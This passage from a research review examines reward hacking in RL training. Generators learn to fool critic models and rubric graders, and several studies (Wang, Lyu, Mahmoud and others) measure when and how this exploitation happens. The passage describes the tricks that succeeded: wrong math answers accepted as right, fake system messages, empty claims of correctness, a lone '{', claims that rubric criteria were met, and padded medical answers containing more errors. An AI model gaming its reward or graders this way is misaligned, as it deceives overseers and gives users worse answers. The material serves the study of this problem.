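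Larger critics did not need substantially less data to get past the 2,000 mark, although one might expect them to. In their 2022 paper, Gao and colleagues add that this result contradicts some other internal findings and may be an artifact of their setup. In the version they published in 2023, they kept the warning about the setup but left out the mention of internal findings.

They also found weak evidence that two critics that predict held-out comparisons equally well resist optimization equally well, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. If this holds more widely, larger critics resist optimization better only because they are more accurate, which is the purest form of the critic explanation.

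They did not find a clean formula for the effect of data. In September 2026 *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning how far the generator may move from its starting point, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

In this argument, optimization means picking the best answer from a set, and the true qualities of all possible answers are assumed to be independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n draws is about σ√(2 log n) above the average when n is large, and selecting it takes about log n nats of optimization. With K nats, the gain over the average is therefore at most σ√(2K), even with a perfect critic.

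The number of comparisons also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the rest, so the most they allow is picking the best of those 2M, for a gain of about σ√(2 log 2M). The lower of this limit and the one set by the KL budget applies. The KL budget should therefore grow with log M, because a smaller budget doesn't make full use of the data and a larger one risks over-optimization.

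This describes the best result the data can support. It does not replace the 2022 curves, which show what happens to an actual generator as it approaches and passes the peak.

To test the formula, the researchers used a reference standard with 70 billion parameters and trained critics with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They used each critic to select from n answers to each of 128 new questions, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true quality it reached at any n. For the smallest critic, a curve based on √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

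The slow growth is well supported, but its exact shape is less certain, since plain log M accounted for 99.0%. When the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the preferences, log M fit slightly better than √log M for the smallest critic.

The test covers only the formula's dependence on M. The researchers selected from fixed sets of answers or reweighted them, and never trained a generator. Each question supplied exactly 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more questions, from 2 in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of questions rather than the number of comparisons.

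The formula sets a ceiling for critics of any size, because the comparisons contain limited information. But the proof assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another. Real critics generalize from the answers they have seen to ones they haven't, and a larger critic may well do this better. The ceiling therefore doesn't measure how much less data a larger critic might need.

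The measurements show diminishing returns from both adding comparisons and enlarging the critic. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%, and in the 2022 experiments β fell only with the logarithm of the critic's size. A developer whose critic is failing can't expect a modest increase in either to move the peak far.

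## A test that separates the gap from the critic's own quality

The 2022 comparison of two generators favored the explanation that exploitation depends on the critic's own quality over the explanation that it depends on the capability gap, though its critics were reward models that output only a score. Wang designed an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations, using ordinary chat models as critics.

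The two generators were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Wang fine-tuned both on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems. The smaller one then solved 33% of 200 test problems and the larger one 61%. Wang next trained each generator with GRPO against a frozen critic for 150 to 250 steps. The eight critics had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and came from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2 families. Wang paired four of them with both generators, three with only the smaller one and one with only the larger one, and ran each of these 12 pairings two to four times.

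A critic took the problem and a proposed solution as input, without the answer key, and output "Yes" or "No" for whether the final answer was correct. It could not reason first. The reward ranged from 0 to 1 and rose with the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

### Why the design has to be crossed

Training one generator against critics of several sizes can't separate the two explanations, because the critic's quality and its lead over the generator grow together. A crossed design combines several generators with several critics, so it can include two pairings for which the explanations predict different results. For example, a middling critic paired with a weak generator may have a larger lead than a better critic paired with a stronger generator. Wang chose two such comparisons after some runs with the other critics had finished, but before training any generator against the 3-billion-parameter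 Qwen critic, which appears in both.

### The gap and the fooled fraction

Wang defines the gap as

gap = logit(AUC) − logit(accuracy), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

The AUC is the critic's, measured on the generator's answers before training, and the accuracy is the share of test problems the generator solves. The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 0.98 to 0.99 counts for more than going from 0.50 to 0.51. For the first comparison the gaps are:

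- 0.5B generator and 3B critic: logit(0.844) − logit(0.33) = 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40
- 1.5B generator and 7B critic: logit(0.873) − logit(0.61) = 1.93 − 0.45 = 1.48 (1.49 before rounding)

A larger gap here means a stronger critic relative to the generator, whereas the usual worry is that the generator outgrows its critic. The gap explanation therefore predicts that the pairing with the gap of 2.40 will resist exploitation for longer and end with less of it.

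Wang measures exploitation by how far the critic's false positive rate (FPR) has risen out of the room it had to rise. With FPR₀ as the rate before training, the *fooled fraction* is

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀).

The value of h is 0 if the rate at which the critic accepts wrong answers has not changed, and 1 if the critic accepts every wrong answer. In the first pairing this rate rose from 0.265 to 0.86, so h = 0.595/0.735 = 0.81. In the second it rose from 0.218 to 0.54, so h = 0.322/0.782 = 0.41. Onset is the first step at which h stays above a threshold for two consecutive five-step windows, and the plateau is the average of h over steps 101 to 150.

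| | 0.5B generator, 3B critic | 1.5B generator, 7B critic |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 2.40 | 1.49 |
| Critic's AUC | 0.844 | 0.873 |
| Onset at h = 0.5 | step 26 | step 90 |
| Onset at h = 0.3 | step 17 | step 45 |
| Plateau | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The pairing with the larger gap reached the 0.5 threshold 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what the gap explanation predicts. In the second comparison, with gaps of 1.76 and 0.99, the pairing with the larger gap again reached the threshold sooner, this time by a factor of 1.9, and had a plateau of 0.98, against 0.65 for the other pairing.

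The factor of 3.5 is less certain than the direction of the effect. The threshold of 0.5 lies above the 7B critic's plateau, and one of the four runs against that critic never reached 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3 the factor is 2.6, although Wang added that comparison after seeing the results. The generator in the first pairing moved less than half as far in KL divergence before exploitation began, so faster movement per step doesn't explain the difference.

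### Changing one model at a time

Both comparisons change the generator and the critic together, but the other pairings let us separate their effects. With the 3B critic, replacing the 0.5B generator with the larger one delays onset at h = 0.3 from step 17 to step 22. Then replacing the 3B critic with the 7B critic delays it to step 45. So the better critic delays onset by a factor of 2 and the larger generator by a factor of 1.3. The gap explanation doesn't allow a larger generator to delay onset when the critic stays the same.

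Four critics faced both generators, so the generator's effect can also be read directly from Wang's results:

| Critic | Onset at h = 0.3, 0.5B generator | Onset at h = 0.3, 1.5B generator | Plateau, 0.5B generator | Plateau, 1.5B generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14.0 | 17.0 | 0.975 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.4 | 22.5 | 0.816 | 0.654 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7 | 34.4 | 0.834 | 0.802 |
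| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.4 | 44.8 | 0.374 | 0.414 |

If the capability gap governed exploitation, the larger generator would start exploiting the critic sooner and exploit it more. With three critics, it started later and exploited them less, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly. The 7B critic is the exception, but its difference in onset is within the noise, and its difference in plateau disappears once Wang corrects for right answers that the answer-reading program had marked wrong.

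The fooled fraction hides one advantage of the larger generator. Before training, every one of these critics accepted more wrong answers from the larger generator than from the smaller one (36% against 27% for the 3B Qwen critic), and h subtracts this starting rate. A more capable generator does make more convincing mistakes, but the table is evidence against the further claim that it also learns to exploit the critic faster.

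The decision rule that Wang had written down in advance led to a different conclusion, that the generator's size matters when the critic is strong. At the 0.5 threshold, the larger generator beat the 7B critic about twice as fast, as the gap explanation predicts. Wang set this conclusion aside because the effect disappears at 0.3 and when measured by KL divergence. That seems right, but the factor of 3.5 also comes from the 0.5 threshold, so the same doubts apply to it.

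### All twelve pairings, and the critic's family

Across the 12 pairings, the plateau falls as the critic's AUC rises, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The plateau's correlation with the gap is −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34). When the gap is instead defined as the ratio of parameter counts, the correlation calculated from Wang's table is −0.45. The correlations for onset at h = 0.3 are weaker, at 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, and both intervals include zero.

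These correlations can't establish that AUC matters and the gap doesn't. That would require the difference between the correlations to differ from zero, and its interval for the plateau runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The two measures are hard to separate partly because the gap is the logit of the AUC minus a constant for each generator, so with only two generators they rank most pairings alike. The intervals are also too narrow, because the pairings share models and Wang's calculation treats them as independent. The direct comparisons are better evidence against the gap than the correlations are.

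Size alone doesn't determine how well a critic resists. Against the same 0.5B generator, three critics of nearly equal size had these results:

| Critic | AUC before training | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 |

The worst of them did no better than the 3-billion-parameter Llama critic, which had a plateau of 0.83. Within each family, the larger critic resisted better, by 0.14 to 0.44 per step up in size. But in the Llama and OLMo-2 families, the two sizes come from different releases, so something other than size may have improved.

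AUC puts these three critics in the right order, but it is only a rough guide across families. The 3B Qwen critic and the 8B Llama critic have almost the same AUC (0.844 and 0.842), yet their plateaus are 0.82 and 0.67. Wang also ran a blind test, choosing a more elaborate predictor based on the first eight pairings and then applying it to three new critics. AUC ordered all three correctly, while the new predictor didn't. This is only weak evidence for AUC, because a random guess would order three critics correctly one time in six.

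Critics differ even more on other kinds of mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites tests that replaced answers with meaningless symbols or stock opening phrases. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these substitutes, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%.

### What the exploited answers look like

At step 57 of one run, the 1.5B generator answered a question about three children who draw pictures. It correctly worked out that Randy drew 5, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen critic, the best one in the experiment, scored this solution 0.82 and accepted it.

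An AI model sorted 220 exploited answers by their first error. In 127 the plan was wrong (such as a missing step or the wrong operation), 54 had an arithmetic slip and 28 misread the question. Arithmetic slips were about equally common under the three Qwen critics (10 of 40 answers for the 1.5B, 12 of 40 for the 3B and 9 of 40 for the 7B). They should be more common under the weaker critics if those critics failed because they can't do arithmetic. In 11 of the 12 pairings, exploited answers were also shorter than the wrong answers that critics rejected, so padding doesn't explain why critics approved them.

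Training seems to have amplified mistakes that the critics were already making. In Wang's example of a problem about the populations of three cities, the 0.5B generator gave two wrong answers before training, and the 3B critic accepted one with a score of 0.32. The trained generator's answer to the same problem was also wrong, and it scored 0.68.

None of this made the generators better at maths. Average test accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any pairing. To test whether the critics were the cause, Wang repeated the training recipe with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5B generator then gained 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the critics did cause its earlier failure to improve. The 0.5B generator gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which may not be a real gain, so the recipe could explain its failure to improve. But the recipe doesn't explain why the 0.5B generator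 got worse with critics. After 150 steps it still solved 32% of the test problems when trained with the answer key, but only 9% with the 1.5B Qwen critic and 2% with the 1B OLMo-2 critic.

Accuracy on the training problems was a misleading measure, since it rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. Wang examined four of these and found that the generator's random samples had mostly become more like its most probable answer, which was no more accurate than before. The same happened early in training with the answer key.

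### How far the result reaches

Testing the critic explanation requires a measure of the critic that doesn't depend on the generator. AUC does depend on it, because how well a critic judges can vary greatly with whose answers it sees. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. AUC therefore partly reflects the capability gap, so a correlation with AUC isn't purely evidence for the critic explanation. The critic's own accuracy at solving the problems would be a cleaner measure, but Wang recorded it for only two critics.

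A weakness of the gap formula is that it subtracts skill at solving from skill at judging as if both were measured on the same scale. A critic that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, whose logit is zero, so its gap over the 0.5B generator would be 0.71. The 1.5B Qwen critic judges better than chance, yet its gap over the 1.5B generator is only 0.29. The two planned comparisons still hold, because the ratio of parameter counts ranks their pairings in the same order (6.3 against 4.9, and 3.1 against 2.0).

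A more serious limit is that 11 of the 12 pairings had a critic at least as large as the generator. Kenton and colleagues say the problem arises when the critic is weaker than the generator, and their finding that an even weaker critic speeds up exploitation fits both the gap and the critic's own quality as explanations. Wang's one smaller critic, Qwen3-0.6B, hardly tests this case because it solved about as many problems as the 1.5B generator it faced, came from another model generation and used a different prompt format. Exploitation began at step 18, against step 17 for the 1.5B Qwen critic, and both plateaus were near the maximum. But exploitation began in about half as many steps as with the Llama 3B critic, which had nearly the same AUC, and the plateau was 0.98 instead of 0.80. This difference could come from the critic's size or its family, and one pairing can't separate the two.

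The experiment also used one set of problems, one training recipe and critics that could not reason before answering. Like the 2022 comparison, it had only two generator sizes, so it can't rule out a jump in exploitation at a higher level of capability.

Finally, this is a single-author preprint, and an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code, ran the experiments, computed the statistics and drafted the text under Wang's direction. Wang reports checking every number and reading all the sampled answers. Wang also locked a written specification before each stage and is unusually open about failed predictions and changes of plan. Those are good reasons to take the paper seriously, but the results still need replication by another group, ideally with larger generators and a weaker critic from the generator's own family.

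### Which flaw the generator finds first

AUC averages over all of a critic's mistakes, while training can exploit a single one. Lyu and colleagues predict that this will most likely be the trick with the highest exposure, which is how often the generator produces it multiplied by how often the critic accepts it. To test whether exposure is the cause, they controlled how often the generator produced each of the 14 tricks by putting it in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples. They rotated these shares across three starting generators, so every trick was rare in one generator and common in another, while the critics stayed the same.

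Multiplying exposure by the 256 answers in a training step gives the expected number of times per step that a trick earns a reward at the start. In one later test, the generator produced a fake system message in 1.87% of its answers, and the critic accepted it 30% of the time. The generator produced an empty claim that the answer was provably correct in 1.40% of its answers, and the critic accepted that 90% of the time. The expected rewards per step were therefore 1.4 for the fake message and 3.2 for the empty claim. Training reinforced the empty claim first, although the generator produced it less often.

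Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation begins. In the main runs, it began after about 280 steps divided by the exposure, which may mean that a trick needs a few hundred rewards to take hold. For the empty claim, the formula predicts step 84, and exploitation began at step 60. In all six tests with only two tricks, including this one, exploitation began earlier than predicted but within the 90% range that Lyu and colleagues had recorded beforehand. In the main runs, no trick with an exposure below 1.9 took hold.

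In six runs, a second trick took hold later, and each time the critic accepted it more readily than the first. Once the first trick appears in most answers, another can spread only if the critic accepts it more often. In the two runs where Lyu and colleagues patched the critic to reject the leading trick, another took over after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

Other experiments support the view that both factors matter. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a critic built to accept any answer containing the word "python". When the trick always worked, the generator's accuracy collapsed, but when it worked half the time, the generator did not learn to exploit it. Ordinary answers in that experiment were mostly right, so an honest attempt was more likely to be approved than the trick. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training always started with two thirds of answers approved,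 but the share of those that were exploits varied. When exploits made up half of the approved answers, accuracy fell from the start while approval rose. When they made up a tenth, both rose throughout the recorded training.

The generator never learned to exploit xVerify, the smallest critic that Lyu and colleagues tested, even though xVerify has only 0.5 billion parameters, a third of the generator's size. xVerify is specialized for comparing answers with a key, and it accepted each trick on at most 0.4% of problems. Qwen3.6, which has 35 billion parameters, accepted a lone "{" on 85% of problems.

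Ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation no better than size did. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) had reported that model-based critics can be more accurate on fixed answers yet more vulnerable in training, and Lyu and colleagues repeated one of its comparisons with the generators held fixed. On hard problems, the generators exploited a critic fine-tuned for checking answers in all three training runs and its untuned parent in one, although the fine-tuned critic was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%). Fine-tuning had raised the critic's acceptance of the "{" trick from 13% to 63%.

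This result seems to contradict Wang's result for AUC because the critics had different jobs. Wang's had no answer key and made many mistakes on ordinary solutions, so AUC measured on those solutions picked up the weakness that training later exploited. The critics here had the answer key and judged ordinary answers almost perfectly. Their remaining weakness was in how they responded to strange answers, which a test on ordinary answers hardly measures.

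Exposure, like the gap, depends on both models, but it isn't a difference in their abilities. A more capable generator raises the risk only if it produces more of what the critic wrongly accepts. That could easily happen with Wang's kind of critic, because the answers that exploited it were ordinary wrong solutions, and Zhou found that after a generator is trained against one critic, such answers also win more approval from critics in other families. The audit Lyu and colleagues propose would not catch them because it currently covers only the 14 known tricks, and a larger generator may find others that nobody has listed.

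## Cheap and strong graders in rubric-based training

Unlike the maths problems in Wang's experiment, a request for medical advice usually has no single right answer, so developers often score responses with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for that request. The critic, here called the grader, marks each criterion as met or unmet. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

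Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the choice of grader matters. They used GRPO to train a generator, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions. In each domain they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but substantially more expensive to run. As a reference standard, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the generator's answers on the same rubrics, but these marks were not used in training.

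### The exploitation rate

To separate exploitation from real improvement, Mahmoud and colleagues compared versions of the generator saved every 25 training steps. A criterion is *newly credited* if the grader marks it as met for one version but unmet for the previous one. The *exploitation rate* is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject.

Take an invented rubric for the question "How should I treat a sprained ankle?":

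| Criterion | Weight | Grader, earlier version | Grader, later version | Panel members who accept it in the later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends rest and ice | 4 | Met | Met | 3 |
| Names three warning signs and explains each | 5 | Unmet | Met | 0 |
| Gives a typical recovery time | 3 | Unmet | Met | 3 |
| Warns against an early return to sport | 2 | Unmet | Met | 1 |
| Explains how to wrap a bandage | 6 | Unmet | Unmet | 0 |

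The reward rises from 4/20 to 14/20. The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, and the panel unanimously rejects one with a weight of 5, so the exploitation rate is 50%. The warning about sport doesn't count as exploitation because one panel member accepts it. If two rejections were enough, the rate would be 70%.

The exploitation rate can also rise because real improvement slows. Suppose 100 new credits include 39 wrong ones, a rate of 39%. If right credits later fall from 61 to 21 while wrong ones stay at 39, the rate becomes 39/60, or 65%. Interpreting a rising rate therefore also requires looking at the panel's own scores.

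### Results for the two graders

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each grader's marks with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained generator. The table gives these results next to the exploitation rates during training:

| Domain and grader | Agreement with panel before training | Wrongly credited before training, as a share of all criteria | Exploitation rate during training |
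|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share of wrong credits before training puts the four runs in the same order as the exploitation rate does, but it understates the difference between the graders. GPT-4o-mini started with about twice as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B in medicine and nearly four times as many in science. Over the whole of training it gave about seven times as many. (The two counts differ slightly in definition, since the later one requires a unanimous panel.)

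In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by the middle of training and then slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. The generator improved at first, but the later gains in GPT-4o-mini's score were mostly exploitation.

The pattern is similar on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians. The grader here was GPT-4.1, which was neither a training grader nor a panel member. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the generator's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The generator trained with the weak grader still finished above its starting point, because the fall erased only about a fifth of its earlier gain (the paper's text gives 25%, which doesn't match its scores).

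A better grader clearly helped, but these results can't separate the gap explanation from the critic explanation, because all four runs used the same generator. They also don't isolate the effect of the grader's size, because GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model and GPT-4o-mini isn't. Mahmoud and colleagues also considered graders that they didn't use for training. Of these, GPT-OSS-20B has only a sixth as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120B but agreed with the panel on more than 90% of criteria in both domains. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 62% in medicine and 68% in science.

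A developer without access to a stronger panel needs another way to know when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that uses only the generator. They put the rubric in the generator's instructions, sample answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This drop in probability shrinks as the generator learns to give such answers without the rubric. When the generator was trained with the weak grader, the drop stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while nothing in the grader's score indicated a problem. Stopping at the right time brought only a modest benefit. In medicine, the panel's score at step 450 was about 0.02 below its peak of 0.38.

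### How reliable the panel is

The panel can be wrong, so Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against about 3,200 pass-or-fail marks from human experts in each domain. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally, so a grader can't score well just by giving the more common verdict. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

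GPT-OSS-120B thus agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. When it credits a criterion that the panel rejects, the panel may be wrong, so some of the 15–28% exploitation measured under this grader may be panel error. The rise in exploitation under GPT-4o-mini is harder to explain this way, because a constant rate of panel error would not cause a rise and HealthBench showed a decline too.

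Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds because they count a credit as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. But the panel members may share mistakes, and if they wrongly reject the same criteria, the true rate could be lower than the measured one. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. The expert check doesn't settle whether the panel members shared mistakes here, because it used different rubrics, and its answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against either grader.

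### Larger generators against the weak grader

Mahmoud and colleagues also varied the generator, which is a better test of the gap explanation. They repeated the GPT-4o-mini medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter generators. The exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three sizes. The panel gave the larger generators' answers higher scores, so these generators were more capable, but about the same share of their new credits was undeserved.

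The larger generators exploited the grader less by another measure, the difference between GPT-4o-mini's score and the panel's. All three ended with similar scores from GPT-4o-mini, but the panel scored the larger ones higher. The smaller difference could simply be the effect Zhou described, with larger generators leaving fewer unmet criteria for the grader to credit by mistake.

A second experiment supports that reading. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 generators of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference standard. Their science test gives every criterion the same weight, so the share of unmet criteria that the grader wrongly credited can be calculated from their results late in training:

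| Generator | Unmet criteria | Wrongly credited, as a share of all criteria | Wrongly credited, as a share of unmet criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 65.6% | 48.3% | 74% |
| 4 billion | 58.4% | 46.7% | 80% |
| 8 billion | 49.6% | 37.3% | 75% |

The largest generator received the fewest undeserved credits, mainly because it left fewer criteria unmet. GPT-4o-mini was about equally likely to credit an unmet criterion whatever the generator's size.

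Like the 2022 comparison of two generator sizes, these results count against the idea that exploitation grows steadily with the generator's lead over the critic, but they don't rule it out. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each size only once, and they stopped the 14-billion and 32-billion generators at steps 450 and 400, somewhat earlier than the smallest one, which they stopped at step 475. The larger generators may also have had a smaller increase in KL divergence per step, as the larger one did in the 2022 comparison. If so, they would have reached the same exploitation rate under less optimization pressure.

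All the generators in both experiments were Qwen models, and other families may behave differently. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model, sometimes alongside others. In one experiment they describe, two Qwen models began exploiting a test program after training on a dataset in which about 1% of the examples contained such exploits, whereas Llama 3.1 8B exploited it little or not at all.

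Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't measure how well GPT-4o-mini could answer the medical questions itself, so we can't tell which generators, if any, were more capable than their grader. They didn't train the larger generators with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader either, and larger generators might be better at exploiting a grader only when it makes fewer mistakes.

### Three kinds of grader error

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the grader had been wrong in each of the 53,447 cases of exploitation from the four main runs. They grouped the descriptions into three kinds of error:

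- *Partial credit for compound criteria* (36.0%). The criterion has several requirements and the grader accepts an answer that meets only some. In the ankle example, the answer might name three warning signs but explain none of them.
- *Treating implied content as stated* (34.6%). The grader infers something that isn't in the answer. It might credit a recovery time because the answer advises patience.
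- *Imprecise matching* (29.4%). The answer covers the right topic or a related idea but not the specific point. It might discuss exercise in general without warning against an early return to sport.

The grading instructions explicitly required the grader to mark a criterion as unmet if any part of it was missing, so many of the errors in the first group came from failing to follow instructions.

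The mix of errors was nearly the same for both graders and changed little during training, but GPT-OSS-120B seems to make far fewer errors than GPT-4o-mini. The stable mix suggests that training mainly amplified existing weaknesses, as in Wang's experiment. If the two graders make the same kinds of errors, GPT-OSS-120B may miss some of GPT-4o-mini's errors when checking its marks, while clearer criteria could help both. However, the similarity may be partly an effect of the method, because the categories are broad and GPT-5.4 was instructed to leave out all subject matter, which could hide differences between the graders.

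These errors may also explain why generator size mattered so little, since even a weak generator can leave out half of what a criterion requires. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that skill matters more when a flaw is harder to exploit. They gave a grader deliberate biases, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise, and trained a 4-billion-parameter generator against it. When asked directly, the generator could produce most of the rewarded features at least 95% of the time, but it produced a strict output format only 66% of the time. In most runs where the generator learned to exploit a bias, the rewarded feature became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps, while the strict format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs. A larger generator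 might have learned the format faster, but they tested only one size.

Some exploitation of this kind is easy to prevent once someone notices it. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a generator learned to claim that its answers met the rubric even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. The researchers had a grader score the answers again, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for each content criterion it credited. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

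### What the rubric leaves out

A grader can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric omits something important. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the original generator with answers from the one trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel judged each pair once with the rubric and once without it. On 432 of 500 questions, both methods produced a winner by majority vote. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained generator's answer on 373 of these. Without it, the panel preferred the original generator's answer on 355. (The paper's text gives somewhat different percentages for the same comparison.)

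The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added about 13 points to a score out of 100. The share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, which lowered the score by only about 0.2 points. Failing every avoidance criterion would have lowered it by 4.4 points. Such a rubric rewards adding relevant material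 even when some of it is wrong.

The trained generator's answers were nearly three times as long as the original's and contained more incorrect claims. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect stayed about the same (−0.01). The increase in errors therefore seems to come from answers making more claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test the cause by training a generator on a more balanced rubric.

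The comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral either. Its instructions included ratings for conciseness and relevance, and a rule that a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. Some of the preference for the original generator therefore reflects those instructions. The loss was much smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points.

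A stronger grader still limited the damage. In medicine, the overall rating given without a rubric fell by 2.26 points when GPT-4o-mini was the grader and by 0.95 when GPT-OSS-120B was. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But even a perfect grader can't penalize a fault that the rubric gives no weight to, so the rubric has to change too. *CARE* (2026) proposes updating rubrics during training as new forms of exploitation appear, while *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in rubrics before training.

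## Critics that reason before they score

The graders GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4o-mini differ in more than *test-time reasoning*, the text a critic writes to itself before scoring, so the medical and science experiments can't show whether reasoning made GPT-OSS-120B harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested the effect of reasoning by building reasoning and non-reasoning critics from the same model family and using them to train the same generators.

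### Small critics that imitate a large one

The design follows the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, with a large model standing in for people:

1. GPT-OSS-120B, at its highest reasoning setting, scored answers to a wide range of user requests from 0 to 9. This produced about 164,000 training examples.
2. Qwen3 models learned to predict these scores. The non-reasoning critics, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score and nothing else. The reasoning critics, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning along with its scores, a step called *distillation*. They then trained by reinforcement learning to get the score right.
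3. Each critic served as the only source of reward for three generators: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Training used GRPO and lasted up to 1,200 steps.
4. GPT-OSS-120B, now the reference standard, scored the generators' answers to 1,000 new requests.

In step 2, critics earned a reward of 1 − (error)²/81 for a valid score and −1 for an invalid one, so a valid score three points off still earned 0.89. Liu and colleagues found that this stage mostly taught the critics to finish their outputs properly. The share of malformed outputs, such as those that never stopped, fell from 5–10% to less than 1%.

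*Krippendorff's alpha* measured how closely a critic matched GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary answers. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, with large differences between scores counting more than small ones. The values here are multiplied by 100, so 0 means chance agreement and 100 means identical scores.

### Larger critics without reasoning

Every generator trained against a non-reasoning critic eventually exploited it severely, whatever the critic's size. Most reached the critic's top score of 9, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose at first and then fell. With larger critics, the GPT-OSS-120B scores generally peaked higher and fell later.

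Gao and colleagues found this pattern with reward models, and here it appears with critics of up to 14 billion parameters. The largest critic was nearly twice the size of the largest generator, so making the critic larger than the generator only delayed the exploitation. Liu and colleagues also penalized the Llama generator for KL divergence from its starting point. They tested four penalty strengths against the 14-billion-parameter critic, and none prevented the exploitation.

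### Critics with reasoning

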